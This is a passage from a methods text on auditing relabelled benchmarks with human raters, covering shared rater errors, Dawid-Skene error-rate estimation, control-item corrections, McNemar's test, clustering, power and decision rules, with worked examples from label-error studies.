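Unclear instructions or shared training can break the assumption that raters make errors independently. In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) expect clinicians with similar training to misclassify the same patients. Difficult items can also lead raters to make the same errors. In a corpus that either Passonneau or Carpenter helped to collect, annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names. Blinding doesn't prevent these shared errors, because it only hides where a label came from.

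When a reference answer exists for every item, researchers can measure how much error the raters share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled the same 1,000 or so items. Had their errors been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item, but this happened on 51. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula turns that into an effective number of independent judges:

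effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

Some of those 51 shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found that 61% of the ImageNet photographs that 66 image classifiers all got wrong were mislabelled. Even so, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reached a similar result with ten other judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. It also found that the shared errors were not simply due to model family, prompt style or training seed.

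Groups of raters can also be internally consistent and still measure different things. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared two human panels that had rated the same items. Both panels' average ratings were reasonably reliable (0.79 and 0.83), yet an automatic judge appeared strongly validated against one panel and was uncorrelated with the other. The comparison covers a single dataset and can't show which panel was right, if either was. Neither panel's reliability revealed the discrepancy, which became apparent only with a second, separately recruited panel.

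### Two raters who misapplied a rubric

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found a shared mistake in their own data. They had asked five language models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two team members marked the replies as correct, incorrect or abstained. Their rubric counts a reply that only asks for the missing detail as abstained.

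Both raters marked the same 120 factual replies to measure agreement. They matched on 92.5% of them, and Cohen's kappa was 0.853, which falls in the highest Landis and Koch band. But 19 of the 120 replies only asked for clarification or declined to answer, and both raters marked all 19 incorrect when the rubric called for abstained. Those 19 make up about one in six of the replies on which the raters agreed. Raw agreement would have been the same if both had followed the rubric.

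The team then reviewed all 468 factual replies that contained clarification or refusal language and recoded 247 of them as abstentions. Until then, the only abstentions in the data had been four empty replies from a model that reached its length limit. The recoding changed the study's main results. Sadi and colleagues report that the models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the questions with a missing detail, and that 52% of the attempted answers to those questions were wrong. Without the recoding, the abstention rate would have been close to zero and the error rate about 68%, because the clarification requests would have counted as wrong answers.

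The review also had weaknesses. The team did it after the scoring, with help from an AI model, and reports no second independent reading of the 468 replies. But the rubric is nearly unambiguous on this point, and the team published every changed label beside the original.

The researchers found the problem by comparing the labels with the rubric's categories, which takes a few minutes and works for any audit. If five raters judge 150 turns and never answer "neither fits", researchers should ask whether the raters knew they could give that answer.

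The same study shows how easily agreement can rise. The two raters also marked how much uncertainty each reply expressed, with a kappa of 0.498. After they reread the definitions and scored the column again, kappa was 1.0. They had clearly settled on the same reading of the definitions, which may well have been the right one, but a shared misreading would also have given 1.0.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

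If raters differ in skill, a vote from a good rater should count for more. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the correct answers. Its data came from five anaesthetists who had used a four-point scale to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery.

The model gives each rater a table of probabilities for choosing each answer, given an item's true category. It also includes the share of items in each true category. If these numbers are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each answer is correct for any set of votes.

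This audit example adapts a three-rater case from Passonneau and Carpenter. The original label is correct on 20% of turns and the revised label on 80%.

| | Votes "original" when the original is correct | Votes "original" when the revised label is correct | Vote on this turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | original |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | original |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | revised |

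The probability that the original label is correct and the raters vote this way is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The probability that the revised label is correct and they vote this way is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Given these votes, the probability that the original label is correct is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although it won the vote by two to one. This is because raters 1 and 2 often vote "original" when the revised label is correct, and the original label had a 20% chance of being correct before the vote.

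In practice nobody knows these numbers, so the method estimates them in a loop:

1. Take the majority vote on each turn as a provisional answer.
2. Count how often each rater departs from the provisional answers, and use the counts as error rates.
3. Use those error rates and Bayes' rule to work out a new probability for each answer on each turn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting the counts by the probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

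Estimating raters' error rates from their votes alone takes at least three raters when there are two possible answers, as Walter and Irwig explain. Each rater has two error rates, so three raters have six, and the share of turns on which the revised label is correct is a seventh unknown. The three raters' votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns. With two raters, there are five unknowns and only three independent numbers.

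The model works well when a panel includes careless raters. Someone who votes "original" 90% of the time whatever the turn has no effect on the result, because that vote is equally likely under either answer. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that with small samples the loop often ends with error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely believable. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak prior assumption that raters are right 60% of the time. This assumption also helps to settle whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong, which the votes alone can't do, as with kappa.

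The model assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it cannot detect mistakes they share. For the panel whose mistakes were all shared, it would estimate that all three raters were perfect. For the panel that shared half its mistakes, it would estimate that each rater was right 90% of the time and the majority 97%, when the true figures are 80% and 86.9%. The model would also fit the three raters' votes exactly, so checking its fit would not reveal the error.

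A model that estimates raters' error rates from their agreement can make the wrong rater look inaccurate. In an example from Walter and Irwig, three doctors read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated that the second reader missed 36% of cases and the other two missed 24% and 25%. The second reader may have been less accurate. But Walter and Irwig say the data also fit the possibility that the other two made the same mistakes, which would make their errors look correct and the second reader look worse than he was.

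A fourth rater provides extra information for testing whether the model fits. Walter and Irwig warn, however, that the test may often miss shared errors and that a poor fit can have other causes. A panel of five is therefore better than a panel of three for testing the model, but extra votes from people who read the same guidelines are a weak check on those guidelines.

### Control items and the error correction

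Control items add information from outside the panel, so they can expose a mistake that every rater makes. Obvious controls such as "We won! We actually won!" catch only carelessness. To catch the misreading of Tom's benchmark, the controls must include turns in which the speaker's words and apparent feelings differ, with answers set by someone who has checked them against the written rule.

Controls can also correct an estimate, as they did in Guo's audit of two image benchmarks, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard. One volunteer checked 200 images from each, excluding ImageNet-Hard images that came from ImageNet itself. The volunteer saw each image with its benchmark label and a dictionary definition, and judged the label correct, wrong or unclear. Guo calls these judgments blind because the volunteer saw no model's output, but seeing the benchmark label may have encouraged the volunteer to accept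 it.

Guo mixed in 30 controls, taken from ImageNet photographs that two earlier teams had relabelled with the same verdict. Half had a correct label and half a wrong one. The volunteer called all 15 correct labels correct. Of the wrong labels, the volunteer marked one as unclear, called 10 wrong and called 4 correct. This gives two error rates:

- *f_w* is the share of correct labels that the annotator calls wrong, here 0 out of 15, or 0%.
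- *f_c* is the share of wrong labels that the annotator calls correct, here 4 out of 14, or 29%.

Another 20 items were hidden repeats. The volunteer gave a definite answer both times on 12 of them, and the two answers matched in all 12 cases. Despite this consistency, the volunteer missed more than a quarter of the wrong labels.

Let *p* be the true share of wrong labels in the benchmark. The annotator calls a label wrong either because it is wrong and the annotator notices, or because it is correct and the annotator makes a mistake. The observed share is therefore

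*p_obs* = *p*(1 − *f_c*) + (1 − *p*)*f_w*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*p_obs* − *f_w*) / (1 − *f_w* − *f_c*)

Excluding unclear labels, the annotator called 10% of the ImageNet-A labels wrong. The corrected share is (0.10 − 0) / (1 − 0 − 0.29), or about 14%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 25%. If 14 labels in 100 are wrong and the annotator misses 4 of them, the audit finds 10. For the ImageNet-Hard images, the correction raises the share from 41% to 57%, with an interval of 40% to 90%. The correction estimates only how many labels are wrong, not which ones the annotator missed.

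The unclear answers matter more than the correction does. The volunteer marked 60 of the 200 ImageNet-A images as unclear. The uncorrected share of wrong labels would be 7% if all 60 of those labels were correct and 37% if all were wrong.

### When the correction is unstable

Thirty controls are too few to estimate either error rate precisely. Four misses out of 14 are compatible with a true *f_c* of about 12% to 55%, which would correct the observed 10% to between 11% and 22%. The uncertainty in *f_w* is more worrying. An annotator who wrongly rejects 10% of correct labels would still make no mistakes on 15 correct controls about one time in five (0.9¹⁵ = 0.21). If *f_w* were 10%, the corrected share of wrong labels in ImageNet-A would be zero, because false alarms alone would explain the whole 10%. A bootstrap would fail to show this risk, as it did with panel C's kappa.

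*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) treats an error rate of zero as uncertain. With 48 known-answer items in each of two conditions, the corrected difference between the conditions could still be anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. An audit like Guo's would need about 80 controls with wrong labels to estimate an *f_c* of 29% to within 10 percentage points.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the annotator can barely tell correct labels from wrong ones. The two error rates then add up to nearly 1, and the formula divides by a number close to zero. This happened when Guo used two AI models to check the ImageNet-A labels. Both models marked the label as wrong on 4.0% of the images, but they marked only 1 of the 14 labels that the volunteer had called wrong. With the volunteer's answers taken as the truth, the denominator was 0.06 and the corrected share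 was 43%, with an interval of 16% to 70%. With a denominator this small, each extra percentage point in the observed share adds about 17 points to the estimate. Guo calls the result unstable and relies on the volunteer's labels instead. The formula also gives a negative share whenever the observed share is smaller than *f_w*.

A large denominator doesn't make the corrected estimate accurate if the controls are unlike the audited items. Guo tested this on 323 images with a known label error rate of 32.4%. Correcting the AI models' judgements with their error rates on random ImageNet photographs gave an estimate of 32.4%, but using their error rates on two sets of images that classifiers had misclassified gave 5.8% and 14.1%. The volunteer's controls were similarly unrepresentative, because they were ordinary photographs on which two teams agreed, while the audited images included sketches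 and objects in odd positions. The volunteer probably missed more wrong labels among the audited images than the controls suggest.

For a relabelled benchmark, the controls need to include mistakes from both sets of labels. A wrong label that a capable model wrote recently may be much more plausible than a crowd worker's old mistake, so raters may miss it more often. If they do, and the controls contain only old mistakes, the correction will understate the errors in the revised set. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a similar problem when an AI judge marks two models' answers. On biology questions, the correction's denominator for one judge was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler found that using a single set of error rates for both models could make the more accurate one appear worse with high confidence.

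## How to test whether the revised labels are more accurate

An audit needs to estimate the accuracy of the revised labels minus the accuracy of the original labels on the same turns. Raters can either score each label separately as correct or wrong, or choose between the two labels side by side. The calculations below assume that the panel's verdicts are correct, except where rater error is mentioned.

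### Scoring each label separately

Suppose a team has relabelled a benchmark and draws 200 turns from it at random, including turns whose label stayed the same. The panel judges both labels on every turn against the benchmark's rule:

| | Original label correct | Original label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised label correct | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Revised label wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

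The original labels are correct on 130 turns (65%) and the revised labels on 150 (75%), a difference of 10 percentage points. It comes entirely from the 60 discordant turns, where exactly one label is correct. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), which compares two methods of translating problems into formal language, calls the two kinds of discordant item fixes and breaks. The names suit relabelling too:

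gain in accuracy = (fixes − breaks) / number of turns = (40 − 20) / 200 = 10 points

Scoring each fix as +1, each break as −1 and every other turn as 0 gives a mean of 0.10, or a gain of 10 percentage points. The variance is the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean, or 60/200 − 0.10² = 0.29. The standard error is √(0.29/200) = 0.038, so the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, is about 2.5 to 17.5 points. The revised labels are probably more accurate, but the gain could be small.

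### McNemar's test

If the two sets of labels were equally accurate, a discordant turn would be as likely to be a break as a fix. McNemar's test (McNemar, 1947) therefore treats the discordant turns as tosses of a fair coin and excludes the rest.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* has an example that can be worked by hand, with 8 fixes and 1 break among 20 items. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, these nine results would be like nine coin tosses. Nine tosses can fall in 512 ways, and 10 of those have at least eight heads, so the probability is 10/512, or 0.0195. Doubling it, because 8 breaks and 1 fix would have been just as surprising, gives a p-value of 0.039. The same calculation for 40 fixes and 20 breaks gives 0.013.

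Many researchers use an approximation instead:

z = (fixes − breaks) / √(fixes + breaks) = 20 / √60 = 2.58

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.010. The two versions can differ more than that. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives a medical example with seven discordant patients in one direction and one in the other, where the approximate p-value is 0.034 and the exact one is 0.070. The paper also reports how often each version gives a false positive in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The exact test's false positive rate never exceeded 3.7%, well below the 5% allowed, so it misses real differences unnecessarily. The approximate test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but was never above 5.4%.

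Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version, which takes the two-sided exact p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split. Its false positive rate stayed below 5% in every scenario they tested. For the 200 turns it gives a p-value of 0.010, and the calculations below use this version.

### Why an unpaired test is wrong here

An unpaired test compares 130 out of 200 with 150 out of 200 as though the two results came from different turns. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses exams to explain the difference between unpaired and paired tests. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, easier questions can't explain the gap, so it is stronger evidence that one student is better.

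In the variance of the difference, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows where this information enters:

variance of difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

An unpaired test drops the last term. It uses only the two totals, so it gives the same p-value for any table in which the labels are 65% and 75% accurate:

| Both correct | Fixes | Breaks | Both wrong | Unpaired p-value | McNemar p-value |
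|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| 110 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| 80 | 70 | 50 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

A relabelling with 20 fixes and no breaks is much more convincing than one with 70 fixes and 50 breaks, but the unpaired test can't distinguish them. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) reports that Dietterich, who compared tests for pairs of classifiers in 1998, also preferred McNemar's test to a test of the difference between two proportions.

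The unpaired test is usually cautious when comparing two models that find the same questions hard, but it can produce far too many false positives in an audit that covers only changed turns. If each turn has one correct answer and one of the two labels is always it, the revised label is correct exactly when the original is wrong. The covariance is then negative, which can increase the variance of the difference, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With equally accurate labels, the true variance of the difference is 1/*n* but the unpaired formula gives 0.5/*n*, so a test that should produce 5% false positives would produce about 17%.

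### Choosing between two labels

In a side-by-side audit, the panel's majority vote decides which label wins each turn. If exactly one of the two labels is correct and the majority picks it, a win for the revised label means the revision fixed an error, and a win for the original means the revision introduced one. McNemar's exact test is then the same as a binomial test on the number of wins. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) used this kind of test when people chose between a model's label and a benchmark's on subjective tasks.

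Here are the majority results of the three panels from the section on kappa, each with 100 turns and three raters:

| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns won by the revised label | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| Turns won by the original label | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| 95% interval for the revised label's share | 66% to 82% | 40% to 60% | 96% to 100% |
| McNemar p-value | below 0.000001 | no evidence of a difference | far below 0.000001 |
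| Fleiss' kappa, votes coded by source | 0.34 | 0.87 | −0.03 |

These are Wilson intervals. For a share *p* of *n* turns, with z = 1.96, the formula is:

[*p* + z²/2*n* ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)] / (1 + z²/*n*)

The more familiar interval, *p* ± 1.96 standard errors, would run from 100% to 100% for panel C, even though another sample could contain a win for the original label. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks whose true accuracy they knew and found that, with 100 items, the familiar 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The Wilson interval did well even with small samples, and common statistics packages include it.

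As the section on kappa explained, the last row doesn't predict which label wins. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found a similar mismatch between agreement and outcome in real ratings. Sixty people rated the coherence of summaries from five sources, with three people rating each summary. Agreement on individual summaries was poor (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22). Steen and Markert then repeatedly split the data into halves that shared neither raters nor documents, and the five sources' average scores correlated at 0.96 between halves. That figure slightly overstates the method's reliability, because each correlation used only five averages and one source was clearly best and another clearly worst. Still, the comparison between sources was stable despite the poor agreement on individual summaries.

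### Three hundred votes on 100 turns

When three raters judge the same 100 turns, their 300 votes are not independent, and a test that treats them as independent can overstate the evidence. Suppose the raters always agree, so that 200 of the votes repeat the first rater's, and they choose the revised label on 58 turns. Testing all 300 votes, of which 174 favor the revised label, gives a p-value of about 0.006. Testing the 100 turns, which split 58 to 42, gives a p-value of 0.11.

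*The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* gives an example of the same mistake, in which three blood samples from each of ten patients are analysed as if they came from 30 patients. Biologists call this pseudoreplication. It is common, or at least was. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%, which gave too little detail to be sure.

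How much the extra votes are worth depends on how alike they are. The usual measure is the design effect, which *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) used in planning a check of an AI judge against human raters:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation

Here *m* is the number of observations in each group. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. For votes grouped by turn, the correlation is Fleiss' kappa with votes coded by source. In panel A the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.343 = 1.69, so the 300 votes are as informative as about 178 independent ones. In panel B they are as informative as about 110. Kappa's use in the comparison is therefore to show how little a third rater adds when the raters agree.

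The simplest remedy is to reduce each turn to one number before testing, either its majority result or the share of its votes that went to the revised label. Panel A's average share is 71.7%, with an interval of about 65% to 78%. Treating the votes as independent would have narrowed the interval to 67% to 77%.

### Turns from the same dialogue

The turns may not be independent either. If the relabelling model got the relationship between Maya and Tom wrong, it may have mislabelled several of their turns. With five turns from each dialogue and a correlation of 0.2 between the results of turns in the same dialogue, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. A hundred turns then give about as much information as 56 independent ones, and panel A's interval widens from 66%–82% to about 62%–85%.

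Correlation between items built from the same question reduces the effective sample size more when each question has many items. *Why LLMs Give In* had 480 items built from only ten medical questions, or 48 per question. Even a correlation of 0.05 between items from the same question would make those 480 items equivalent to only about 143 independent ones.

The effect of grouping on the standard error is hard to guess in advance. Miller calculated standard errors for real models' scores with and without allowing for groups. On DROP, where many reading questions share a passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same maths questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading benchmark. These ratios are for a single model's score. The ratio for the difference between two sets of labels could be larger or smaller,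 so an audit team has to estimate it from its own data.

The bootstrap from the section on kappa does this without a formula, as long as the team draws whole dialogues and recalculates the revised label's share of wins each time. Suppose panel A's 100 turns came from 20 dialogues:

| Turns won by the revised label, out of five | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dialogues | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

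Drawing dialogues rather than single turns widens the interval from 66% to 83% to about 63% to 86%. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) used the same method on 304 database queries, each of which appeared under many conditions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise kept all the paraphrases of a question together.

McNemar's test needs a correction for the same reason. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compared patients' answers with those of relatives who answered the same questions on their behalf. Each pair of people contributed several answers, so the study used a version of the test by Durkalski and colleagues. With equal numbers of turns per dialogue, it takes this form:

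statistic = (sum over dialogues of fixes − breaks)² / sum over dialogues of (fixes − breaks)²

For the 20 dialogues above, this statistic is 50²/260 = 9.6 (p = 0.002). The ordinary test gives 50²/100 = 25, with a p-value below one in a million. Panel A's result is significant under both tests, but a closer result might be significant only under the ordinary one.

Twenty dialogues are still very few. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even intervals that accounted for groups were too narrow when samples were small, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage. It is better to avoid the problem by drawing one turn from each of 100 dialogues, although raters then have to read five times as many dialogues.

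### Raters with their own leanings

Even with each turn reduced to a single result, the results are still not independent, because the same three people judged every turn. Blinding stops them from favouring a label because it is the revised one. But one rater may tend to read sadness into many turns, and if the relabelling often changed joy to sadness, that tendency will repeatedly favour the revised label.

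Steen and Markert simulated ratings of equally good summarisers, letting raters differ in which they preferred by as much as their real raters had. When the same three people rated every summary of 100 documents, standard tests found a significant difference in about 40% of trials instead of 5%. The simulation used scores on a seven-point scale, so the rate for choices between labels would be different. The result is still alarming because most audits also have the same few people rate every item.

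Steen and Markert recommend a mixed model, a regression that estimates the variation between raters and between items along with the overall preference. For an audit it could be:

log odds of choosing the revised label = overall preference + dialogue effect + turn effect + rater effect

An overall preference of zero means that a typical rater has no preference on a typical turn. The other three terms vary around zero, and the model estimates how widely. If raters vary a lot, the interval for the overall preference becomes wider. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* compared five language models on 100 orthodontic questions. It fitted a simpler statistical model, with only an item effect, to measure how strongly answers to the same question were related.

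As with kappa, three raters are too few for any model to estimate reliably how much raters differ. A team with only three raters should say that its result describes those three people's judgement. It should also report the share of each rater's votes that went to the revised label, so that readers can see whether the result depends on one person.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring that the same raters recur. They used 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people, and simulated comparisons between two models, one slightly worse than the other. Resampling the raters separately for each conversation gave a p-value of 0.019 for the difference in accuracy. Keeping the same resampled raters across all the conversations gave 0.045, just below the 0.05 threshold.

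To compare the two sets of labels overall, it may be better to spread the votes over more turns. Steen and Markert found that, for a fixed number of ratings, one rating on each of many summaries gave more reliable comparisons than several on each of a few. Suppose the revised label is correct on 60% of turns, the original is correct on the other 40%, and each rater picks the correct label 80% of the time. With three votes on each of 100 turns, the majority is expected to favour the revised label on 57.9% of turns, about 1.6 standard errors above an even split. With one vote on each of 300 turns, the expected share is 56.0%, but this is 2.1 standard errors above an even split because there are three times as many turns.

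Pandita and colleagues got a more mixed result. One rating per item was enough to show a difference in accuracy for a set of social media comments, but the safety conversations needed 40. One vote per turn is also too few to calculate kappa or to judge any particular turn reliably. A reasonable compromise is to have several raters judge a subset of turns, which is enough to estimate agreement, and to spread the remaining votes over new turns.

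### How many turns an audit needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If the revised label is correct on a share *p* of the discordant turns, the number of discordant turns needed for a two-sided test at the 5% level is approximately:

*n* = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))]² / (*p* − 0.5)²

| True split between revised and original | 55:45 | 60:40 | 65:35 | 70:30 | 75:25 |
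|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discordant turns needed | 783 | 194 | 85 | 47 | 29 |

A 60:40 split would be a worthwhile improvement, but an audit of 100 turns would probably miss it. To get 194 discordant turns, the team would need to collect about 650 turns at the rate in the separately scored sample, where 60 of 200 were discordant. It would need about 230 if it sampled only changed turns and 85% of them were discordant. Sampling five turns per dialogue, with a correlation of 0.2 between turns in the same dialogue, would multiply either number by 1.8.

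Most human evaluations are smaller than this. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, collected 117 comparisons in which people rated the output of language systems, and 69% of the comparisons used 100 items or fewer.

A small study, such as an audit of 25 turns, will probably exaggerate any significant difference it finds. Card and colleagues give the example of a system that 65% of people prefer. A sample of 25 people has only about a 30% chance of producing a significant result. The result is significant only if at least 18 of the 25 (72%) prefer the system, so every significant result in its favour overstates the true preference.

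Detecting a small gain over a whole benchmark takes a much larger sample. In Miller's formula, the sample size is the variance of the score differences times 7.85 (for 80% power at the 5% level), divided by the square of the smallest gain worth detecting. With 30% of turns discordant, detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 2,600 turns. This is the main reason for auditing only changed turns. The two labels on an unchanged turn are identical, so the score difference is zero and there is no need to pay raters to confirm it.

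### From the changed turns to the whole benchmark

Suppose panel A's 100 turns were all the changed turns in a benchmark of 1,000. The relabelling fixed 75 labels and broke 25, and the other 900 contribute nothing to the difference:

gain for the whole benchmark = (75 − 25) / 1,000 = 5 points

When the team audits only a sample of the changed turns, the formula is:

gain = share of turns changed × (fixes − breaks) / changed turns audited

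The model changed 600 of the 5,000 labels in Tom's benchmark. In an audit of 150 of the changed turns, raters preferred the revised label in 96 and the original in 31. The estimated gain in accuracy is 0.12 × (96 − 31)/150 = 5.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3.6 to 6.8.

The 5-point estimate for panel A requires the audited turns to be all the changed turns or a random sample of them, and every turn to count equally in the benchmark's score. It also requires exactly one of the two labels to be correct on each turn. If both were acceptable on 20 of the 100 turns, and the panel had split 15 to 5 on those, the real gain would be (60 − 20)/1,000, or 4 points. The majority must also be right. Random mistakes would pull the split towards 50:50 and make the estimate too low, while a mistake shared by all the raters could make it too high or too low.

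Panel A judged every changed turn, so the result for this benchmark has no sampling error. The interval of 66% to 82% is useful for predicting how the same relabelling method would do on other turns of the same kind. Wang makes a similar distinction between a model's performance on a fixed set of questions and the ability the questions are meant to measure.

A gain of 5 points also doesn't show how accurate the benchmark has become, because the 900 unchanged turns may contain no errors or hundreds. Northcutt and colleagues had the same problem in their study of test sets. On ImageNet, a program flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images, and crowd workers checked only those. The workers rejected 2,916 labels, or about 6% of the total. Northcutt and colleagues treat this error rate as a minimum because nobody had checked the other 44,560 images.

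To estimate the accuracy of the whole benchmark, the team must also sample unchanged turns and weight each group by its size. Suppose it checks 100 of panel A's 900 unchanged turns and finds 8 wrong labels, which suggests 72 errors among the 900. The estimated accuracy is then (25 + 828)/1,000, or 85.3%, for the original labels and (75 + 828)/1,000, or 90.3%, for the revised ones. Because 8 errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, the revised accuracy could be from 84% to 94%, but the gain would be 5 points in every case.

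Guo used this kind of weighting for ImageNet-Hard, which combines images from several sources. For the half of the images that came from ImageNet, Guo took the error rate from ReImageNet, an existing set of corrections, and for the rest, from one annotator's judgements. Guo then weighted these rates by the size of each part and estimated that about 36% of the benchmark's labels were wrong.

### Ties, "both" and "neither"

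In the audit of Tom's benchmark, 23 of the 150 turns had no majority preferring one label over the other. Suppose that on 10 of these turns a majority of raters answered that both labels fit, on 5 a majority answered that neither did, and on the other 8 no answer had a majority.

The 15 turns with a majority for "both" or "neither" are not discordant, so they drop out of McNemar's test. They stay in the denominator of the gain because the relabelling made no difference on them, and leaving them out would inflate the gain. The choice of denominator also affects the win rate, so a report should state whether the revised label won 64% of all audited turns (96 of 150) or 76% of those with a winner (96 of 127).

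For the 8 turns without a majority, the panel hasn't established whether either label is correct. Counting them as no difference gives a gain of 43 points on the audited turns. If all 8 were breaks, the gain would be 38 points, and if all were fixes, it would be 49. Reporting these bounds takes one line. Guo reported the same kind of bounds for unclear answers, which made up 126 of the 450 in that audit.

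If the test doesn't offer "both" and "neither" as answers, raters who think both labels fit still have to pick one. If they tend to pick the revised label because of its style or familiarity, their choices will look like evidence that it is more accurate.

### Fixing the decision rule beforehand

The rule for counting votes can change the result considerably. Northcutt and colleagues counted an ImageNet label as an error if fewer than three of five workers chose only that label, which made 54% of the flagged labels errors. But at least three workers chose the program's suggested label on only 1,428 images, or 26%. For the rest of the rejected labels, workers chose both labels, chose neither or had no majority. A team that wanted to replace labels automatically would need the 26% figure.

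Panel A shows how a team could exploit this. By majority vote, the revised label wins 75% of turns. If the team decides afterwards to count only unanimous turns, the revised label wins 50 to 10, or 83%. There may be a good argument for requiring unanimity, but it is less persuasive if the team makes it after seeing both results.

Card and colleagues recommend writing an analysis plan before collecting any human judgements. For an audit, the plan should state how the team will draw turns and handle ties, how many votes a label needs to win, which control failures exclude a rater, and which test is the main one. Guo settled the analysis in three dated amendments before any human labels existed. A team can still change the analysis later if it also reports the planned one.

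The plan should also list any subgroups. A team that tests each of the seven emotions separately has about a 30% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent and the relabelling made no difference (1 − 0.95⁷). Holm's method limits this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies such corrections to every comparison made, including any the user doesn't report.

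Finally, a team that wants to show that two sets of labels are equally accurate has to decide in advance how small a difference counts as equal. Panel B's 50–50 result doesn't show equal accuracy by itself. If its turns were the 100 changed turns in a benchmark of 1,000, the interval of 40% to 60% would correspond to anything from a loss to a gain of about 2 points in accuracy. That would be close enough if the team had set its limit at 3 points, but not if it had set it at 1.

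## Audits in which blinded raters choose between two labels

In the best-known audit of this kind, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to check suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, six of images, three of text and one of sound recordings. The workers could also answer that both labels fitted an item or that neither did. An audit of dialogue labels in 2025 seems to have offered only the two labels, and its result is much harder to interpret.

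### Four options: ten test sets in 2021

There were too many labels to check by hand (QuickDraw, a set of doodles, has 50 million), so a program first flagged those that looked wrong. It used a classifier's predictions for items not seen in training. Suppose a photograph was labelled "tiger", but the classifier gave "cheetah" a probability at least as high as the average it gave "cheetah" for photographs with that label. The program counted that photograph as a probable cheetah. From these counts it estimated how many labels in the test set were wrong. It then flagged that number of items, starting with those whose original label was least probable relative to the most probable alternative.

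The audit covered all the flagged items in eight of the ten sets and a random sample of them in the two largest. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged each item independently. They saw the item, some clear examples of both classes, and four possible answers: the original label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. The original label was kept if at least three of the five workers chose it alone. The audit cost $1,623.

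The workers were blinded to the source of each label. The screen, reproduced in an appendix, identified the two labels only by class name, as options (a) and (b), in random order. The main text of the paper calls the labels "given" and "predicted", but the workers did not see those terms. However, they saw only flagged items, and a worker who noticed the number of odd pictures could have guessed that the labels were under suspicion.

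The last five columns of this table show what the majority of workers chose:

| Test set | Flagged items checked | Original label | Suggested label | Both | Neither | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 85 | 10 | – | 3 | 2 |
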